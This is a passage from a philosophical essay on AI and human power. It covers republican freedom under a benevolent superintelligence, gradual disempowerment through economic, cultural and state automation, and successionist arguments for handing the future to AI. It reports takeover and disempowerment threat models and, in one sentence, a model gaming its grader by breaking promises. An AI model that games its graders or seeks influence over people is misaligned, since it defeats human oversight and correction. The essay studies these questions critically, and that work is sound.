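Luck then replaces the AI with God. God is at least as powerful and intelligent as any machine. People cannot overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and they have no control over what God does, however good God's reasons. Everything Sparrow says about the AI seems to apply to God too, so anyone who accepts his argument should also hope that God does not exist. A republican can accept this conclusion, and some people do hope that there is no God. But the parallel is awkward for anyone who finds Sparrow convincing and would still welcome a perfectly good God.

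They might try to reject premise 3 for God alone, arguing that a perfectly good being cannot want to do wrong. Luck replies that an AI's design might limit it in the same way. He also doubts that such a limit would prevent it from being an agent, since most people cannot want to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

Luck rejects the first premise. He grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that they should want to be completely free. He compares two futures. In the first, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests gives people technologies that slowly corrupt them. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or may soon build one, and eventually they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future goes the same way until the AI, which can act against human interests, stops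 the attack. Luck thinks the second future is obviously better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving an agent of the right kind able to step in when that is right.

The second future is better, but Pettit's theory can explain why without giving up premise 1. The basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise together, and exterminating others is not among them. An AI that could only prevent wars of conquest would therefore leave those liberties intact. Luck's AI has much wider power, including the power to lock the teacher's harbour. To justify that, Luck would have to show that nobody could build an AI with only the narrower power.

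Luck also concludes more than the example supports. He says that one should weigh the good done by interfering against the freedom lost, so it is worth stopping a parent who burns a child with a cigarette but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly. On this reasoning, losing freedom is bad even when something more important outweighs it. Yet Luck concludes that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, so long as the right kind of agent caused the loss. Sparrow, who allows that people might sometimes have to accept being pets, could agree with the weighing and still call the result a loss.

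Luck also draws support from the case of parenting. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some degree. Suppose a father takes his daughter to a football match he wants to see, when a morning at the museum would have done her more good. Someone would have to watch families constantly to ensure that no parent could do such things with impunity, and this would destroy the intimacy children need. Gheaus therefore considers some dominating power over children justified, though regrettable.

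Luck uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He says that children's mental abilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he expressly declines to argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves. Used this way, the example doesn't beg the question about competent adults, but it gives no reason to think that dominating them is permissible. If he added that adults are like children compared with a superintelligence, he would beg the question by assuming what Sparrow denies, that superior intelligence entitles its owner to rule.

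Gheaus's reasoning does not extend easily to adults. Republican theorists often ask whether people control the power over them, but she thinks this question doesn't suit young children, who lack the authority to consent or refuse. She asks instead whether the power serves the child's interests, which include becoming autonomous and making more decisions as she grows up. Adults have the authority to refuse, and most can leave a relationship that harms them. Nobody could leave a superintelligence that controlled the planet, and its power over people would not end as they grew up.

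Her proposals also count against a single benevolent ruler. Because parents' power is dominating, she wants to reduce it by dividing it. Parents would lose the right to exclude other caring adults from a child's life, and every child would have secular godparents or good day care to turn to if things went wrong at home. The equivalent for AI would be several independent systems, none of which could stop people from turning to another.

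### Could any crowd be a master?

Sparrow's argument fails if Pettit's theory of freedom is wrong. Simpson argues that the theory must be wrong, because nobody could ever be free by its standard.

He starts from the republican account of government. The state protects people from one another, and the people keep the state from becoming their master by being ready to resist it. People are not normally organised for a revolution, so republicans must say that a group can have a power before it organises to use it. But if a population could bring down a government by acting together, it could also crush any one of its members.

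Simpson's simplest case has a slave and three benevolent masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together. Simpson says the slave is still dominated, since only the masters' goodwill protects him. He then describes an Indian village where upper-caste people once attacked Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste system, for drawing water from the shared well. Every villager now rejects caste, and a young Dalit man draws water without thinking of danger. Only his neighbours' moral convictions protect him. Pettit holds that moral convictions are not enough, because people can act against them or give them up. On his view, the young man is therefore unfree, as is anyone else who lives among people who could join forces against them.

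Simpson concludes that Pettit is wrong to require an external check. It must be possible to be free even when some other people are restrained only by their own virtue. This conclusion would help defenders of friendly AI, because if decent neighbours can leave a person free, perhaps a decent superintelligence can too.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group of people who might join forces does not yet have the ability to interfere. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people who live nearby would be strong enough together to overpower her. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't act together unless each knew that the other wanted to and both knew of a plan, such as where and when to meet. Ordinary strangers don't know these things, and asking is risky.

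Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable team" for a group that meets these conditions and lacks only the shared wish to interfere. The white customers of a café in the early twentieth-century American South could be one. If each knew that the others would back anyone who told a Black customer to leave, they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee. A democratic people can be a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution without being one against the jogger. The habits that make citizens rally against abuses of power would also turn them against anyone who tried to raise a mob.

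This is convincing about strangers in a park but less so about the village. The neighbours know one another, and older people remember how the attacks happened. If they came to hate Dalits again, they might quickly discover that they agreed and know what to do. So by Lovett and Pettit's test, the young man might be dominated even now, by people who wish him well. *Freedom and Trust*, also from 2019, is a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen judges that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say for certain.

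The reply does not answer Sparrow's charge against a friendly superintelligence. Pettit now distinguishes between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the mere possibility *that* a dominating agent will appear. A superintelligence that ran the world would already be an existing agent, would know its own strength and would need no allies. Even if it consisted of many separate copies, they would probably form a capable team more easily than people do, since each could predict what the others would do.

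### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Republicans usually test whether a powerful agent can interfere by imagining that it changes its mind. A kind master, for example, could beat his slave if he turned cruel. This test is harder to apply to an AI whose design prevents it from ever wanting to interfere. Philosophers of religion face a related puzzle. *The Best Thing in Life is Free* (Timpe 2018) discusses scholars who see a conflict between God's freedom and a moral perfection that God cannot lack.

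According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an inner restraint as a real check only if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A man with a paralysing fear of water can't drag a teacher off her boat, however much he wants to. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the phobia stops the man from acting on his wish, while the AI's design stops the wish from arising. But Pettit also accepts outside checks that take interference "cognitively off the menu", and engineers who design an AI this way might be imposing such a check.

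The answer should depend on whether anyone could remove the limit. If the AI could rewrite its own motives, it would resemble the kindly master, who is harmless only while he stays kind. If a company could rewrite them, the company would have power over everyone through the AI. If no agent could, no agent would be able to interfere, and people would not be living by anyone's permission. The machinery might still fail, and people should worry about that in proportion to how likely it was.

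It also matters what the AI cannot want. An AI that could not want to harm people might still lock the harbour for the teacher's own safety, and Pettit treats such paternalism as a clear case of domination. People would escape domination only if the AI could not want to override their basic liberties in ways they did not control. But if its makers prevented it from ever acting against what humans wanted, it could not stop the attack on the aliens. So its makers would have to specify in advance which choices it should protect and which it might prevent. Democracies settle such questions by argument and change their answers, but nobody could correct an AI whose limits were unalterable.

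### Losing power without losing anything else

The teacher sails in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, only the weather could have stopped her. In the second, a superintelligence could have stopped her but never would. In both, she has the same health and money, can do the same things, and gets what she wants. Republican theorists say she is less free in the second world, so on their view a person can be disempowered without losing welfare, options or satisfied preferences. Anyone who doubts this must reject the theory or explain the loss in some other way.

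One explanation is that being under another's power changes how people live. *Being Free, Feeling Free* draws on the historian Quentin Skinner to describe how people in servitude try to guess their master's wishes, flatter him and lower their ambitions. Under a ruler who dislikes risk, the teacher might never have thought of sailing, and a survey would then find her content. But these effects depend on people knowing about the power and being unsure how its holder will use it. If they trusted the AI completely, or had never heard of it, the effects might disappear, but Pettit would still say that it dominated them.

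The loss must then lie in the relationship itself, in depending on another's permission to live as one does. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans usually base the value of non-domination on a person's well-being, while Kantians such as Rainer Forst base it on duty. On the usual view, the second world is worse for the teacher only if well-being includes more than comfort and satisfied wishes. Valuing non-domination in this way resembles claiming that human control has final value, but non-domination is a more modest good. The teacher can have it without controlling the future, as long as she has no master.

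The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks having a kindly master is wrong mainly because it makes you inferior to another person. Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora, to show how his own view differs. He says that on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed to her and regretted his power. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another. If so, living under a superintelligence would not in itself make anyone inferior, and the complaint would be against any humans who controlled it. Sparrow's image of the pet combines the two complaints, because a pet is under its owner's power and also ranks below its owner.

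Other critics deny that there is any loss. Matthew Kramer, as Simpson reports, imagines a gentle giant with overwhelming power who lives as a recluse, and says the giant's neighbours are free. Luck similarly asks whether people should hope that no benevolent alien civilisation is advanced enough to overpower them. If unused power takes nothing away, a friendly AI should be judged by how likely it is to interfere and how bad that would be.

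Even for republicans, it may be unfair to compare life under a superintelligence with a world that has no masters. A woman whose husband beats her, in a district where the police never come, already lives at his mercy. A superintelligence that reliably stopped him would free her from his power and put her under its own. Domination comes in degrees, and she might reasonably prefer the superintelligence, as someone might prefer a kind master to a cruel one. Republicans would add that she should have had police and courts that she and her neighbours could control, though Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described.

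## Humans no longer needed by the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without having a master, unlike the teacher in the sailing example, who lives under one. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks. People lose influence because employers, governments and audiences find, one decision after another, that a machine does the job better than a person. By the end, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

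Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. They think today's systems are fairly well aligned, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems depend on human labour and thought. Suppose a mining company pays for a clinic in a remote town, without anyone having to vote for it, because sick miners dig less coal. If machines replace the miners, the company no longer gains anything by funding the clinic, and the miners can no longer strike to try to keep it open.

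### The economy

American workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and the workers they displaced could move into other jobs. AI might do nearly all cognitive work, including those other jobs. Wages would then no longer be households' main source of money, and firms would produce for whoever had the money.

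Each firm would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose business to a faster rival that lets AI decide. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on software. And if firms and students expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes that outcome more likely.

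Data from 2026 give mixed evidence on the first step, the replacement of human workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied American payroll records and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks. The researchers warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it emerged before generative AI was widely used.

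The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But the Banque de France study also found that fewer people were leaving their jobs, and that firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

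The evidence so far fits the beginning of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would fit equally well if young people were only having a harder start to their careers. The theory is also hard to refute early on, because in their simplified model wages rise for a while and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not count against it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment growing among experienced workers whose knowledge comes from practice. The fall in hiring may matter more in the long run, because a firm that hires no beginners will eventually run short of these workers and will then have another reason to use AI.

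### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art, as something that evolves. Ideas compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A useful recipe spreads because it feeds people, whereas a sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. This dependence on people limits how harmful an ideology can become, though it has still allowed a great deal of harm. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of the world's text, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it.

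The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is only partly convincing, because Sydney first spread among humans who found it entertaining. An idea that spread widely among AI models without human interest would be a clearer case.

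Culture is also harder to judge than the economy because people's preferences may have adapted to it. For example, a man who grew up with AI companions may prefer them to human friends. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but say we can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push rulers towards more inclusive institutions, since a government that wants skilled workers and a willing army has reason to offer schooling and political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper's evidence for what happens when the need weakens comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else. Taxes on AI companies could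 have the same effect, and AI might also replace the police and soldiers that oil-funded governments still need.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxes. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as teachers, nurses and soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so historical cases are only partial tests of the theory.

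### How a loss in one place weakens correction elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another, because influence passes between them whether or not it serves people. If companies stop paying wages, voters can elect a government that taxes the companies and shares out the money. But companies that grow rich by replacing workers could pay for campaigns against the laws that would restrain them, as tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to sway governments and public attitudes to smoking.

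Even a successful correction may move the problem from one area to another. Suppose the government taxes the automated mine and pays everyone in the town a generous income. The townspeople are comfortable again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it cuts off a district that votes against it, people there have no wages to fall back on and no labour to withhold. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the state but make policy depend more on whatever shapes their opinions.

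*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this very large claim. In the original argument, disempowerment could begin anywhere, because companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to use AI.

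### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people lose influence compared with AI systems while keeping, or even improving, what they have in absolute terms. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. The comparison illustrates the result better than the process, since these peoples lost much of their influence through conquest.

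In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs or exercise basic freedoms. For example, AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy until families in a very rich economy could not afford food. The paper also compares people in this condition to "cattle in an industrial farm", which have food and shelter but no say in anything. In Sen's terms, hunger is a loss of well-being and total loss of control is a loss of agency, and a society could suffer either one without the other.

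An invented example shows how a relative loss can turn into an absolute one. Suppose total income is 100 units, of which humans receive 60 and AI systems spend the rest on projects of their own. The economy then grows twelvefold. Human income doubles to 120, but its share of the total falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Manufactured goods cost the same as before, so people can buy twice as much medicine. Land is different, because there are only 100 plots and nobody can make more. If humans and AI systems each spend a tenth of their income on renting land, the figures are as follows:

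| Illustration only | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,200 |
| Human income | 60 | 120 |
| Human share of income | 60% | 10% |
| Rent per plot | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Plots that humans can rent | 60 | 10 |

People can buy twice as much medicine but only a sixth as much land. Whether to measure their influence as a share or an amount therefore depends on what they want to do with it. Curing an infection takes a certain amount of money, however much anyone else has, but winning an auction, an election campaign or a lobbying battle takes more than rivals have. Relative disempowerment can still harm people when everyone's income is rising, depending on how many of the things they need are in fixed supply and whether the law lets AI systems compete for them. A rule that reserved 60 plots for humans would prevent the loss of land in this example, as long as humans still had enough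 influence to keep the rule.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a relative loss of power a huge waste of human potential, even without any absolute loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources to ends they had chosen. Others think humanity might do well to hand over that choice.

### Each person or humanity?

The 60 per cent in the example matches labour's share of American income, but in reality most of the other 40 per cent goes to owners of capital, who are also human. If machines did all the work and shareholders took all the profit, workers would lose their income, but nearly all income would still go to humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a version of this point. It finds the argument for gradual disempowerment most convincing when that argument relies on either misaligned AI or power concentrating among a few people, and so doubts that the argument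 identifies a separate danger.

A separate danger would have to be one in which even the owners lose control. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes a regime that gathers power for itself from a bad equilibrium that none of the participants wanted. Imagine that ten families own all the AI companies, and that each would like to slow down and employ more people. Any family that did so would lose its business to the other nine. The families would still be rich, but none of them could change the economy's direction alone. They might be able to change it by agreeing among themselves, so humanity's loss in this case is partly a failure to coordinate.

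AI systems might also come to own things themselves. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors expected assumptions about AI rights to fail first. The questioner was still unsure when the effects would amount to human disempowerment and not just a concentration of power. The distinction may make little difference to the miner who has lost his job and his bargaining power, but it matters more for the remedy. Redistributing shares would help against the ten families but would do little if no shareholder could control the companies.

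### How much influence do people have now?

Like the farmer in Malawi, most people have little influence over large events today. A participant in the same discussion said they had "very little sense" of what their shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in their companies. AI cannot take much influence over the economy from a person who already has almost none.

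The power ordinary people do have is mostly shared or local. A majority of voters can remove a government. A nurse can resign, and if many nurses resign together, the hospital has to respond. People also benefit from being useful, as the miners did from their clinic, but this is not clearly a form of power. The miners did not choose or control the clinic, and benefited from it because the company's interests happened to coincide with theirs.

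Being needed has not always protected people. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them cruelly. Nurses have power because their hospital needs them and because they can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which depended on human labour have done abhorrent things, and claim only that the dependence set some limits. That is plausible, but it makes their case more modest. If AI made human labour unnecessary, people who are free to refuse work would lose bargaining power, while people who are forced to work would lose their value to those who exploit them, who would then have one less reason to keep them alive.

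Some writers therefore think the paper is too optimistic about how well societies work now. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such models assume societies function well enough to understand the problem and respond to it. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* describes today's world as full of corruption, coercion and failed coordination, which AI is likely to make worse. A reader replied that these were "human safety problems", best solved by finding out why people behave unsafely. If these writers are right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and are less able to defend it.

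### Why AI adoption is the wrong measure

Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31 per cent of the firms using it said that it had made them more productive. Even if every firm used AI, that would not show whether humans had lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many would welcome the help.

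Surveys of AI adoption can miss a loss of human control. For example, two accountants might work at firms that use the same software equally often. One asks it for a draft, finds two errors and rewrites the conclusion. The other signs whatever it produces, because she has forty reports to finish and no longer remembers how to check them. A survey would count them both as users. It could also miss a serious loss of control where adoption was low, for instance if a country's electricity grid operator was the only organisation using AI and nobody there could overrule it.

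Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These are better than counting users, but several of them still measure how much AI does rather than what people can still do. The paper lists distinguishing helpful use from harmful displacement as an unsolved research problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports the same gap in its field, where nobody has yet formally defined gradual disempowerment.

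The forum post suggests combining such figures with interviews and other social research. Interviews might show that the second accountant has no time to check anything, though people can be mistaken about how carefully they check. A more direct test would be to slip wrong recommendations into her work and see whether she catches them and whether her firm lets her act on what she finds. For collective decisions, researchers could ask which groups of humans still have enough votes to decide the outcome. People may also keep the final say while their judgement changes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that teams of humans and AI could outcompete unaided humans while the teams' work drifted away from human values.

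### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička says that in these scenarios feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. A belief can have large effects whether or not it is true. Customers who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them useless, they might organise long before it did. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break like this, caused by the expectation of a technological threshold. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike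 in 2023, partly for protection against AI. Psychologists have also found that people who feel that a freedom is under threat often try to restore it.

Other mechanisms work through institutions. Early decisions can be hard to reverse, as when the British parliament chose a railway gauge in 1846. The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. He expects some countries to restrict AI and others to embrace it, perhaps with violent conflict between its supporters and opponents.

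The criticism is right that the original paper says little about political movements, but it overstates the case, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss forces that counter disempowerment, including regulation, taxes on AI revenue and the "antibodies" that societies develop against harmful media. They expect competition to wear these defences down. Jedlička's historical examples give their view some support. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he points out that a failed revolt can leave the existing order stronger.

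The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. If a studio could produce equally good scripts without them, a strike would cost it nothing. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on timing. Jedlička argues that fear of a technology can spread faster than the technology, which is a good reason to expect resistance while people still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to worry that the benefits of AI will arrive first, and that the people it harms early will have the least power to object, such as graduates who can't strike because nobody has hired them.

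Differences between countries could help or harm people. A country that kept humans in important roles would show others that it was possible, but it might fall behind. The most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička's argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden upheaval, and warns that having escaped past technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one.

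### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently loses any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI or depending on it is not enough to meet this definition.

Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid. If parliament can order engineers to take over and they could do so within a month, the country has delegated a great deal but can still reverse the decision. Thirty years later, those engineers may all have retired, and nobody else may understand the equipment. The energy minister could still legally switch the system off, but doing so would black out the country. Even then, the loss may not be permanent, because the country could train new engineers. Sienicki and Sienicki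 stress that a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments spend their money and their best analysts on visible crises, and so lose the staff who could plan ahead or challenge an AI system's decisions. In Sahoo's view, no government rebuilds that expertise, because doing so would take money from the next crisis and from AI systems that seem to do the work better. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures follow from the feedback loops the model assumes, not from data on real governments. The weakest step is the claim that rational institutions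 would never pay to rebuild. A bad enough failure of the AI system might persuade them to, if someone still knew how to start.

The permanence condition is useful because, under it, not every automated office counts as a step towards catastrophe. But it defines the loss of humanity's future, and a temporary loss of control can still be very serious. If people regained control after eighty years, humanity would have recovered, but many people would have lived and died without any say in how they were governed. Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence should be divided among people and which decisions it must cover, so permanent rule by a small human elite might not count as a loss for humanity, as with Bales's disenfranchisement.

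## A peaceful handover of the future to AI

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could permanently lose their influence yet remain numerous and prosperous. Some writers think such a future might be good. Suppose the average person becomes ten times richer over two centuries, while humanity's share of the world's income falls from nearly all of it to 1 per cent. AI systems own most companies, draft most laws and decide what happens on other planets. Nobody has used force. A potter in Leeds has an excellent doctor, a large garden and no worries about money.

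Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, argued in a January 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that a future of this kind need not be bad. He said that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution. Few people regret that loss, he argued, because individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off and most other people gained. He also compared AI systems to children, whom most of us are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals, provided they do so peacefully and lawfully. He suggested that AI systems may be moral patients, which are beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In an April 2024 discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had complained that the word "disempowerment" covers both the potter's future, which he would accept,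 and one in which people are poor and oppressed.

This is milder than successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026) describes a New York symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor", where most attendees regarded AI as humanity's rightful heir. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) calls the attraction of such ideas "The Lure Of Surrender". If AI is better and smarter than people, standing in its way can look parochial and selfish. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI have mixed feelings about their work, and that successionism lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. That may be why some of them believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and people who stand to lose power also have motives for rejecting it.

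### What happened to the aristocrats

Barnett took the example of the aristocracy from *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blog post that used it to warn people who hope humans could live as shareholders once machines have taken their jobs. According to the post, Europe's landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Their capital was land, while the high returns came from factories and railways. Most of the growth went to new firms, so buying shares in established ones would not have kept them dominant. A founder could also buy one mine with a small loan and pay for the next out of profits, which left outside investors with little of the gain. Barnett agrees that humans will probably lose their dominance in a similar way, but is much less troubled by it.

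Readers of the post disagreed about how the aristocrats' families fared. One said the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this claim considers only the survivors, and asked about the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty. A third cited an estimate of three to four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, about 2 per cent of the population, and thought very few families could still live off their land.

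Barnett's claim is consistent with this, because he says only that a relative decline need not hurt. But the aristocrats who did well had advantages that humans might lack. A count who gave up his privileges peacefully became a citizen with the same vote as his former tenants. He could also earn a living by running a factory or practising law, because the people who had overtaken him still needed managers and lawyers. Machines might do every job better than humans, and humans could not count on keeping an equal vote. Barnett suggests that people might upload their minds to computers and join the AI systems, much as some aristocrats became industrialists, but nobody can upload a mind yet.

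The two cases also differ morally. An aristocrat's loss of power seems just because that power was largely over other people, who had a claim to be free of it. Human influence over the future is comparable only if some AI systems have a similar claim to be free of it.

### Whether property and law would protect people

In the same discussion, Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people would have property, as retired people do, and that the law would protect it. He said everyone already depends on the restraint of a much stronger party. If the rest of the world decided to rob you, you could not stop it, but you probably don't live in fear of this because society enforces laws against robbery.

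Turner doubted that laws would bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have passed a law to keep humans out of their habitat. Humans are better placed than dolphins, since they would write the first laws and train the first systems. But the law protects each person partly because the people who enforce it are individually just as weak and rely on the same rules. AI systems would have a similar reason to uphold the law if they held their property under the same law as humans, because seizing human property would set a precedent that strong systems could use against weak ones. They would lose that reason if they had separate rules for dealing with one another.

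Turner also pointed out that humans would need to earn as much on their capital as AI systems did. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and it grows by 3 per cent a year, while the AI systems' wealth grows by 6 per cent. After a century people own about a third of the total, and after two centuries less than 3 per cent, although they are by then about 370 times richer than at the start. Barnett could accept this result, but whether the potter could depends on the price of land and on whether the owners of 3 per cent can still get the law enforced. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi accepts that a future outside human control could still be good for people and their values. But he thinks this would be very hard to achieve, and especially unlikely if people lose control unintentionally.

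### Children and heirs

People don't usually consider it a catastrophe when one generation hands the world to the next, but parents have partly shaped the people who take over from them. A daughter may reject her mother's religion, but she learned from her mother how to speak and what counts as cruel, and the two have much the same needs.

Developers arguably shape AI systems more deliberately than any parent shapes a child, and they train them on a vast amount of human writing, so these systems could closely resemble humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that even unaligned AI systems will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. However, a system can have a concept without caring about it, just as a fraudster can understand promises without meaning to keep them. OpenAI's o3 model broke promises to please its grader, which shows that training can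 produce motives that developers did not choose.

Inheritance is also easy to accept because parents die, so they give up influence that they could not have kept. AI systems would take over from people who were still alive, and from those people's children. If AI systems are humanity's children, the handover disinherits their human siblings, such as the potter's granddaughter, who would inherit a garden instead of a share in running the world.

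A will can also give away only what belongs to the person who makes it. A woman can leave a friend her own house, but not her neighbours' houses. A company that builds a successor to humanity would be giving away influence that belongs to billions of other people. Voters worldwide would have a better claim to give it away, though their decision would still bind people not yet born. In the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody decides to give the influence away.

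### Whether AI systems deserve influence

Barnett thinks the boundary between biological and silicon minds is morally arbitrary, and that sentience is a far more plausible place to draw the line. This seems right, but it means his own argument depends partly on whether AI systems are sentient. If they feel nothing, humans would be the only members of an AI-run civilisation whose lives could go well or badly. No one would correspond to the tenants and workers who gained from the aristocrats' decline, and the case for the handover would depend entirely on how humans fared.

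If AI systems are sentient, utilitarians like Barnett, who want to satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, have to count the systems' preferences alongside human ones. This doesn't by itself entitle the systems to govern, since a two-year-old's interests also count fully and she cannot vote. An argument for giving AI systems power also needs to show that they can govern themselves, and that beings who can do so should share power over what affects them. Both claims may be true of some future AI, and together they would justify giving it a share of power. The size of that share would depend on whether each copy of a system counts separately, because a company could copy one a million times in the week before an election.

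One reader asked whether Barnett was proposing "complete, advance capitulation" to whoever takes over. If so, the reader joked, Barnett should hand over all his stuff, since he need only change his values to be happy about it. The objection is that any takeover looks good to people whose values have adapted to it. Barnett can answer that his standard is fixed in advance, and that a violent or unfeeling successor would fail it. He also expects his view to become more popular, but if AI systems write most of what people read by then, its popularity will not be much evidence that it is true. The same reader suspected that most of the view's supporters would not be human, and wondered whether they would care about humans in return.

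### When control over others is wrong

If AI systems became persons, it might be wrong for people to keep control of them. Nyholm (2022) observes in *A new control problem?* that writers on AI usually treat control as good and its loss as bad. In the rest of life, whether control is good depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control, perhaps for its own sake, and condemn one adult's control over another.

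Nyholm thinks that some AI systems can count as extensions of the people who use them, so a hospital that controls its diagnostic software is exercising a kind of self-control. A robot that is a person, or that looks and behaves like one, creates a dilemma. Losing control of it might be dangerous, but complete control over it would be mastery over another person or a symbol of such mastery. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons and bases his argument mainly on the symbolism. He would prefer that people not build humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

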